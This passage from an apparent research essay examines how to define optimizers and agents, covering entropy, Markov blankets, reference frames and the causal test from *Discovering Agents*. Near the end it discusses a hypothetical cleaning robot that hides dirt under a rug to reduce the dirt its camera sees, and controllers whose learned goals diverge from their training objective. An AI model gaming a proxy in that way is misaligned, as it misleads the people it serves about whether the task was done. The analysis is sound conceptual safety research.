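Samengo's answer to such cases is that observers assign a purpose to something whose entropy falls only when they can't see what produces the order or when tracking it would take too much effort. The purpose must also help them predict. If the demon stopped working two days a week, the claim that the gas wants to shrink would fail on those days. Observers assign no purpose to the tea because the cold room is an obvious explanation. As with the goal-prediction definitions, the verdict then depends on how much the observer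 knows.

A more practical problem is that her boundary assigns the goal to the gas, although the demon chooses when to open the door. By the same method, someone could leave the cleaning robot outside the boundary and conclude that the goal of getting the dirt into the bin belongs to the dirt, and Filan's inspector would learn nothing about the robot.

Some features of these examples don't depend on the observer. Daniel C points out that the demon's capacity to go on sorting depends on its free memory. If it started with 1,000 blank cells and has filled 600 with random records, it has room for 400 more, whatever anyone believes. If the molecules follow a simple pattern, it can save space by storing a short rule. He therefore favours measuring a state's entropy by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Someone still has to choose the subsystem and how finely to describe it, but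 after that the observer's beliefs don't affect the entropy.

Daniel C also describes three ways for an agent to reduce a subsystem's entropy: releasing heat, filling its memory with records, or using information it already has. As an example of the third, somebody with an accurate list of which of ten coins show tails can turn those coins over. The coins lose 10 bits of entropy, but the list doesn't get longer and, in principle, no heat has to be released. A ball can't do this because it has no record of where it is. An observer who measured only how far a ball and a planner each converged would miss this difference.

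### Asking about the whole instead of the liver

Flint responds to the liver example by widening the boundary. His system consists of a person working to make money, the rest of the economy and the world. The basin contains the states in which the person is healthy and has that goal, and the target is a high bank balance. The person can overcome many obstacles, so the whole is an optimizing system.

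The liver is necessary for this, just as a car needs its fuel pump to move, but Flint says it would be a mistake to look for one part of the car that is the true "engine of locomotion".

His comparison with a planet and its star is an imperfect example of a question without an answer, though, because "Which one does the orbiting?" is ambiguous but can be split into clearer questions that have definite answers. The Earth and the Sun both circle their common centre of mass, which is about 450 kilometres from the centre of the Sun and 150 million kilometres from the Earth. So the Earth does nearly all the moving, while the Sun's mass determines the length of the year.

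Filan also needs a verdict on a single part, the inspector's controller, which will go into systems that don't exist yet, such as a robot in a customer's house. Deciding whether the test room is an optimizing system doesn't settle what will happen in that house. While the controller sits on a disk, it isn't steering anything, so there may be no optimizing system to judge.

He needs a property of the controller from which he can predict what kinds of whole it would create. Toxicity is a familiar property of this kind. Arsenic does no harm without an organism to poison, but a chemist can still label the jar as poisonous because he knows what arsenic would do to one.

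Flint's approach leaves some room for this. He says that some optimizing systems, such as a robot moving a vase, have high "duality", meaning that people can roughly separate the part that optimizes from the part that it optimizes. He warns only that some systems, such as a tree, can't be divided this way, and that even a robot has components, such as a battery, that may not clearly belong to either part. A whole controller may well belong clearly to the part that optimizes.

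One commenter considered finding the optimizing part by looking for the part whose damage would stop the system from working. This test misses any optimizer that has a backup, as does removing parts one at a time. The commenter gave the counterexample of an AI that keeps working when one of its servers fails.

A better test is to move the part between systems, as Oesterheld imagined doing with his odd organism, and check each time whether the whole system converges. If a controller makes the visible dirt disappear in twenty very different rooms, the inspector has good evidence of what it will do in the next one. The liver fails this test for the same reason as before, and now the cap fails too, because it doesn't gather water in any bottle. The test keeps Flint's idea that only whole systems converge, while giving Filan a verdict on one component. Its faults are that a valley passes, since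 it brings almost any ball to the bottom, and that the inspector has to run or simulate the controller.

### Four conditions and a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the boundary is only one of the choices that affect whether something counts as an agent. They describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, which is close to what "optimizer" means here. Following earlier philosophers, they give four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its circumstances to pursue that goal.

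The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. The same question can arise with a learning program, because the agent could be its whole neural network or only the last few layers.

A wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its action, because the ball and its operator make it fall, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. Abel and colleagues also mention that the energy came from outside the wall, but the source of the energy is a poor guide. To topple a free-standing wall 3 metres high and 20 centimetres thick, a push has to raise its centre of mass by only about 3 millimetres, and the centre then falls about 1.4 metres. Nearly all the energy therefore comes from the wall's own height, while the bird got its energy from food.

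A more useful question is what the wall would have done if nothing had hit it. Answering it requires a causal model, and someone has to choose the model's variables. Abel and colleagues, citing a causal account by Kenton and others, say that whether we find an agent can depend on which plausible set of variables we choose.

Which goals an object has depends on the principle people choose for dismissing trivial ones, as with the goal-prediction definitions. Without one, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone who looks at it that it is a rock.

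Whether something adapts depends on which changes count. A thermostat turns on the heat when the room gets cold, so it adapts if any change in output counts. But it always follows the same rule, so it doesn't adapt if only a change in the rule counts. By the looser standard, a rock rolling downhill also adapts, since it changes direction when the slope does.

Abel and colleagues call these four choices a reference frame, and conclude that nobody can measure a system's agency without one. They are right that the verdict depends on such choices, as the cap and the ball show. But it doesn't follow that the choices are "arbitrary", as they call them.

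Some verdicts are the same in every reasonable frame. The claim about causal variables is only that "there exist cases" where two plausible choices disagree, and the claim about adapting covers "many" systems, so neither rules out cases where all plausible choices agree. The broken thermostat, for example, puts out 20 °C however hot or cold the room is. It doesn't adapt even by the loosest standard, which requires only that its output sometimes change in response to something, so it fails one of the four conditions in every reasonable frame.

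A verdict can also be right or wrong once the frame is fixed. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to a chosen level of description and timescales, but denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect" and compares systems only under matching choices. One of its conditions is that the candidate's choice of action affects what happens outside it. A stone has only one available action, so its choice conveys $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits and it fails over any length of time. In the same frame, a robot that can reach four different places passes.

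The reason for asking whether something is an optimizer also narrows the choice of boundary. Filan's inspector is about to connect a controller to a camera and motors and leave it running for, say, a year. He should put the boundary where the controller meets the camera and motors, and look at what could happen within that year. He could raise the controller's score by adding dummy variables to the description, but that wouldn't help him predict what the controller will do to a house.

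Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, though they mention Dennett's test of usefulness as a candidate. If some principles turn out to be more defensible than others, the choice isn't arbitrary. Where sensible frames still give different verdicts, as they do for the working thermostat, the inspector can report both and say which choice causes the difference.

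### Letting the system fix its own boundary

Another way to avoid an arbitrary boundary is to look for one in the system's own statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. If $\mu$ stands for the internal variables, $\eta$ for the external ones and $b$ for the blanket, the requirement is that

$$P(\eta,\mu\mid b) = P(\eta\mid b)\,P(\mu\mid b).$$

For someone who already knows the state of a Markov blanket, learning about the outside reveals nothing more about the inside. A stone's outer layer is an obvious candidate, since sunshine and rain affect the interior only through it.

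A stone therefore passes the test by design. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) attempts a theory of every "thing" that is statistically distinguishable from other things. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) treats having a Markov blanket as part of what it means to be an object of study at all.

Critics led by Raja argued that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. In *One person's modus ponens*, Ramstead (2022) replies that the chance of finding at least an approximate blanket approaches 1 as systems get more variables. If he is right, blankets seem unlikely to settle where the boundary goes, because one might exist around the cap, another around the capped bottle and another around the kitchen.

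It is also unclear whether a stone always passes. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions whether sparse connections are enough to produce a blanket. When a stone warms in the sun, its interior and the soil around it both still hold some of the morning's heat at noon, so someone who knows only the surface temperature at noon could learn more about the interior by measuring the soil. Measuring the soil would add nothing if they knew the surface's whole temperature history. The stone may therefore pass only if the blanket is defined as the surface's history rather than its state at one moment.

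*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) uses histories, and requires more than a Markov blanket to describe an agent. It divides the blanket into sensory states and active states, and the inside can influence the active ones. "Inert" things have no active states. "Strange" things have active states that affect the inside only through the senses, as when people learn what their hands have done by looking at them. The paper suggests that strange things may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour.

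Whether a stone counts as inert depends on how it is divided up. Suppose the outermost layer is the sensory part of its blanket and the layer just beneath is the active part. Heat from the interior reaches the second layer directly, and heat from outside reaches it only through the first, so the second layer fits the description of an active state. The stone still isn't strange, because the second layer also warms the interior directly. The typology classifies the stone correctly through a condition on how the parts affect one another, since the blanket only establishes that there is an object.

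Finding objects is still useful. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) proposes algorithms for dividing a complicated system into objects and inferring the rules by which they interact. These algorithms might identify the cap and the bottle from a record of how their pieces move, without determining whether either is an optimizer. A blanket can also move. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) asks where a skilled craftsman's boundary lies when he is using specialized tools, the same question Bohr raised about the stick.

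A commenter on Flint's essay suggested a measure of individuality instead. A part of a system scores higher the more information it shares with its own future state, and the measure can also take the part's environment into account. In the simplest version, the score is the mutual information $I(S_{\text{now}};S_{\text{later}})$, which is the number of bits that observing the part's present state provides about its later one.

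A stone gets the highest possible score on this measure. Suppose it could have any of 1,024 equally likely shapes and keeps whichever one it has. Its present shape then gives all 10 bits of information about its later shape. A ball that could start in any of 1,024 places in a valley scores 0 for position, because it ends up at the bottom wherever it started. Convergence erases information about the starting state, so the measure is lowest where optimization is greatest by Flint's definition.

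This makes it a poor test for optimizers, but it might help locate the optimizing part of a system already known to converge. When a robot carries a vase to its place, the vase's starting position doesn't affect where it ends up, while the goal in the robot's memory stays the same and determines the outcome. An inspector could look for a part that does both, but in the valley that part is the ground.

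## Whether the optimizing belongs to the designer

A bottle cap does nothing, but somebody chose its shape so that it would keep water in. Filan called it "just a rigid object designed by some optimiser". Hubinger and colleagues agree, and say that the cap has a purpose, which is what something else optimized it to do, but no goal, which is what a thing itself optimizes for.

The bottle cap itself does not optimize, even though something optimized it and whatever made it is an optimizer.

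In other cases, an object does something useful that nothing optimized it to do. Suppose a chess grandmaster spits out her chewing gum, and it happens to seal a cracked pipe. She is an optimizer and she shaped the gum, but she didn't optimize it for sealing pipes. And if lightning struck a scrapyard and somehow assembled a working route planner, the planner would optimize even though nothing had optimized it.

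### Downstream from an optimizer

A commenter on Filan's post wanted to keep the comparison test but draw a weaker conclusion from it. If water is much more likely to stay in a bottle because of the cap, then the cap is "downstream from an optimizer" of water staying in the bottle. This is right for the cap, because its designer did want the water to stay in.

Filan replied that the new definition was still too broad. Holiday Inns would not exist without natural selection or without the Earth's crust, so the definition implies that both are downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. It also implies that his liver is downstream from an optimizer of his income.

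The hotel chain may well want more hotels, but the crust is billions of years older than the chain. The commenter therefore added that a system has to be *causally* downstream of the optimizer, meaning that the optimizer must have helped to bring it about. This excludes the crust and natural selection. It also mostly excludes the liver, which grew before its owner thought about earning a salary. If he later gives up drinking to keep his job, though, his pursuit of income affects his liver, and it seems fair to say that he has optimized it a little.

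Requiring the right causal order still doesn't rule out lucky side effects. Suppose the builders of one hotel tip their spare rubble down a hillside, and years later the heap stops a landslide from destroying another hotel in the chain. A company that wants more hotels produced the heap, and there are more hotels because of the heap, but nobody put it there for that reason. The commenter expected the definition to need further conditions.

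Another suggestion in the same discussion was to look at mediation. The liver affects the bank balance only by affecting health, so health would be the liver's goal. To stop this reasoning from going all the way back to the liver's exact physical effects, the suggestion added a penalty for complicated goals, with complexity measured in the describer's own vocabulary. For most people, "keeps its owner healthy" is much simpler than a list of the liver's chemical functions. A medical scientist might find the list simple enough to use, so the liver's goal would depend on the describer's education.

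Preferring the nearer effect can also give the wrong answer about what the maker wants. A bottling company wants profit, and the cap contributes to profit only by keeping the water in. The rule identifies keeping the water in as the goal, which is a sensible description of the cap's purpose but not of the company's. Filan hoped that the idea of a subgoal might help, because whether a program treats one thing as a step towards another is a fact about its computation. But using that idea to find out what the cap is for means examining the designer.

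### A test for doing something because of its effects

The heap of rubble saves a hotel, but people would have dumped it in the same place even if it hadn't. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use a similar test to define agents. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

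Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

They illustrate the test with another mouse that can go left or right for cheese. This time the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

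$$0.75\times0.9 + 0.25\times0.1 = 0.7,$$

and going left gets it with probability 0.3.

Suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The mouse will start going left. Suppose instead that the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. A mouse that has learned about the ice will also set off to the left, in order to end up on the right. A clockwork toy that always heads right would do as well as the mouse at first, with the same 0.7 chance of reaching the cheese, but it would keep heading right after either change.

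The test also checks that the mouse changes its behaviour for the sake of the consequences. A mouse that moved only to get the cheese would have no reason to respond to the cheese's location if its choice no longer affected where it ended up. A further check separates ends from means. If getting the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese.

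### Trying the test on the cap

Suppose bottle necks changed so that screwing on a cap cracked them. Caps would then cause leaks. An existing cap would stay the same, so it fails the test. A designer who knew about the necks would have made something else, perhaps a stopper or a snap-on lid, so the designer passes.

The result depends on what the model includes and on when the change happens. Kenton and colleagues show this with a thermometer, its blueprint and whether its readings are correct. The table applies the same steps to a bottle cap.

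| Variables in the model | What changes, and when | What the test finds |
|---|---|---|
| Cap and water | Necks start to crack after the cap exists | No agent |
| Cap and water | Necks start to crack before anyone designs the cap | The cap is a decision, aimed at keeping water in |
| Drawing, cap and water | Necks start to crack before anyone designs the cap | The drawing is a decision, aimed at keeping water in |
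| Drawing and cap | The factory starts to read drawings differently, before anyone designs the cap | The drawing is a decision, aimed at getting a certain cap |

The test can classify a bottle cap as a decision, which looks odd for a piece of plastic. Kenton and colleagues consider the corresponding result for the thermometer "not unreasonable", because somebody did decide to produce that kind of thermometer. The variable "cap" stands for which cap was made, and that would have been different if necks had cracked. The finished cap doesn't adapt to anything. So the test finds the designer's choice whenever the model lets the design change in response to outcomes such as cracked necks, but the model can show that the choice came before the cap existed only if it has a separate variable for the drawing.

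The check for ends and means does what mediation was supposed to do. Suppose the company's sales no longer depended on whether its bottles leaked. If the company would then stop adapting its caps to the necks, keeping water in was only a means to sales. But if the model has no variable for sales, the test will classify keeping water in as the end. The liver is an easier case. Income did not shape it, because it would have grown the same way if employers had never paid anybody. The heap of rubble also fails, because the builders would have tipped it in the same place if the second hotel had stood somewhere else.

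The designer of a bottle cap may be a company in which one person draws caps, another prices them and a third chooses among them. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) decide whether a group counts as one agent by asking whether its joint actions can be viewed as rational and goal-directed. The company might count as the cap's designer by this standard even if no single employee compared all the options.

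### Counting the maker as part of the thing

Kenton and colleagues discuss how much of a system's creation process to include when judging whether it is an agent. If someone modifies a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat already on the wall will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

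They regard it as an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. They say that people looking for goal-directed behaviour will often need to consider how a thing came about, though they admit this may seem inconvenient.

A reader of the forum post announcing *Discovering Agents* objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, so it is strange to call a thermostat plus its creation process an agent. Such an agent would span years and include some people in an office. In the same discussion, a co-author of the paper said that a thermostat "inherits its agency" from the humans who designed it. The word "inherits" is misleading because a thermostat can't use its designers' ability to come up with another thermostat. It is clearer to say that the designers adapt and the thermostat doesn't.

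Another reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The author answered that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. The author also suggested the term "proper agents" for things that are agents in themselves, rather than only inheriting agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. An ant probably wouldn't quite qualify.

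This experiment is much harder to carry out on a liver than on a bottle cap. An inspector can ask the cap's designer what she would have drawn for a different neck, but can't rerun evolution with different chemistry. The author replied to doubts about practicality by saying that the experiment doesn't have to be feasible to be useful, because knowing what would count as an answer makes the question clearer. This is true, but the test still works best on things whose makers are around to ask.

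### Three dams and a stone

Suppose three similar valleys each have a dam 2 metres high, holding back the same amount of water. A landslide made one dam, beavers made another, and engineers built the third. Most people would say that nothing optimized the landslide dam, that the engineers optimized theirs, and that the beaver dam is somewhere in between.

The comparison definition, by contrast, gives the landslide dam a much higher score than the beaver dam. Suppose the chance of a pond a year after the landslide dam disappeared would be 1/256, since there might be another landslide. The landslide dam then scores 8 bits. If the beaver dam disappeared, the beavers would probably build another one. If that made the chance of a pond 3/4, the beaver dam would score only 0.4 bits. The landslide dam scores higher because nobody is around to replace it.

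Under the convergence definition, all three ponds behave like the ball in the valley. Suppose each pond covers a hectare and its stream brings in 50 litres of water a second. If somebody pumps out the top 10 centimetres, or a million litres, the stream replaces it in about five and a half hours, and then the surplus flows over the dam. The ponds behave differently only if someone knocks a hole in the dams and the system's boundary includes the beavers or a repair crew.

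| Definition | Each dam with its pond | With whatever made the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The same score, if nobody rebuilds | Depends on what would happen without the makers |
| Convergence | All return to the same water level | The beaver and concrete dams can also recover from a hole |
| Internal search | No dam searches | The engineers search, the hillside doesn't, and the beavers may not |
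| Goal prediction | The same prediction for all three | A goal helps to predict repairs to the beaver and concrete dams |
| Causal test | No dam would adapt | The engineers would, the hillside wouldn't, and the beavers might |

The results in the middle column are unavoidable. A flood could, by an enormous coincidence, leave sticks and mud arranged exactly like a beaver dam. Any definition based only on the dam and its effects, however detailed, must treat the two alike. Kenton and colleagues make a similar complaint about Orseau's definition, which is based only on what a system actually does and so might count the rock in the pipe as an agent. Distinguishing the dams requires information about where they came from or what maintains them. For the same reason, some philosophers ground a thing's function in a history of selection.

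To apply the causal test, we ask what would have happened if the valley floors had been too porous for a dam to create a pond. Rain would still have loosened the same hillside, and it would have fallen in the same place, whereas the engineers would have sealed the ground or built somewhere else. Kenton and colleagues include a case like the landslide, in which one thing causes a second, which causes a third, and their method correctly finds no agents in it.

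What the beavers would have done depends on how they decide where to build. Suppose a beaver piles up mud and sticks wherever it hears running water. If someone played a recording of a stream on dry land, this beaver would pile them on the loudspeaker. On porous ground it would keep building for as long as it heard water, even if no pond formed. Its building would be like the spinal reflex, which could have been different only if the species had evolved somewhere else. A beaver that noticed the missing pond and moved to another valley would pass the test even with the same evolutionary history.

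In *Agency from a Causal Perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, depending partly on its speed. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. On this view, the beaver dam is an intermediate case because beavers adapt at least slowly.

One could object that evolution isn't an optimizer, in which case nothing optimized a liver or the dam a beaver builds by reflex. A critic of the comparison between evolution and machine learning gives the example of side-blotched lizard populations, whose throat colours seem to change in a repeating cycle. If a population keeps returning to where it started, it is hard to say what evolution is moving it towards. Others reply that evolution still improves a population's fitness under the conditions at the time. The causal test can avoid most of this dispute,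 because it depends on whether beavers would have evolved other habits if mud had not held back water, and they might have done so even if evolution has no overall target.

A stone picked up on a beach and used as a stopper is a different kind of intermediate case. The sea shaped the stone, and the person who uses it doesn't change it. But suppose one stone in 64 fits the bottle, and the person keeps trying stones until one does. This raises the chance of a good fit from 1/64 to almost 1, which is 6 bits of optimization. The person has optimized which stone is in the bottle, but not the stone itself.

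This stone could be identical to the rock that blocks the pipe and fit just as well. Oesterheld's method, which infers a goal from a structure, would give no basis for distinguishing them if applied only to the stone and the hole. The causal test does distinguish them, because if the bottle's neck had been narrower, the person would have chosen a smaller stone, whereas no one would have put a bigger rock in a wider pipe. Designing a cap is much like choosing a stone, except that the designer can also choose shapes that don't exist yet.

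Nobody even has to put the stone there. Suppose the tide wedges a stone into the neck of a lost bottle. Somebody finds the bottle, sees that the stone is a good stopper and leaves it in. If it had leaked, they would have taken it out. From then on, the stone is in the bottle partly because it keeps things in. The same would be true of the landslide dam if people in the valley came to depend on the pond and decided not to clear the rubble away.

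### A controller and its training

Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller much as a designer might adjust a drawing of a bottle cap until the cap fits. Kenton and colleagues accordingly count the training process as an agent. They generally do not count the finished policy as one, because training has ended and the policy will not change if its actions start to have different effects. Hubinger and colleagues likewise point out that a finished controller's output no longer depends on the objective used in training. Deleting the reward function after training would not change the controller's behavior.

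A trained controller can do optimizing of its own, so Filan's inspector still has reason to worry. When conditions change, a bottle cap that no longer serves its purpose leaks, but a controller can fail at its purpose while doing something else very well, like the cleaning robot that sweeps dirt under the rug. Hubinger and colleagues cite people who decide not to have children, although evolution selected their ancestors for passing on their genes. In both cases, anyone who predicted the behavior from what training or evolution had optimized for would be wrong.

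Including the training in the model can hide this problem. If the designers had rewarded the robot for polished floors instead of clean ones, training would have produced a different controller. The causal test would therefore identify the reward as the end, which is correct for the robot and its training together. But the inspector wants to know what the robot will do in a customer's house, where nobody will retrain it, so he should keep the finished controller fixed and change the effects of its actions.

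For example, someone could swap the wires to the left and right wheels of two trained robots. One robot might turn away from every patch of dirt for as long as it ran. The other might make a few wrong turns, reverse its steering and go back to work. The robot that recovered would have adapted without retraining, so it would be closer to a proper agent.

He could then find out what this robot was trying to do by giving it a transparent rug. There would be just as much dirt under the rug, but the camera would now see it. If the robot learned this and stopped sweeping dirt under the rug, that would be good evidence that it had been trying to reduce visible dirt. If it carried on, it might only be following a habit of pushing dirt towards rugs.

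A controller whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change can still adapt in this way. MacDermott and colleagues take four levels of adaptation from Dennett and think that language models probably belong on the highest, the level of agents that learn from others. One of their reasons is that people can teach a model things in its prompt. A model told in its prompt that the "save" command now deletes files might stop using the command without being retrained. A commenter on *Discovering Agents* raised the related difficulty that people can change their policy after a single event. The inspector therefore can't assume that a finished policy is like a finished thermostat, and has to test it.

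A controller can fail the causal test and still be unsafe. The robot that never recovered from the swapped wires fails it, as the thermostat does, but with its wires connected correctly, the robot might still hide dirt under the rug in every house that has one.
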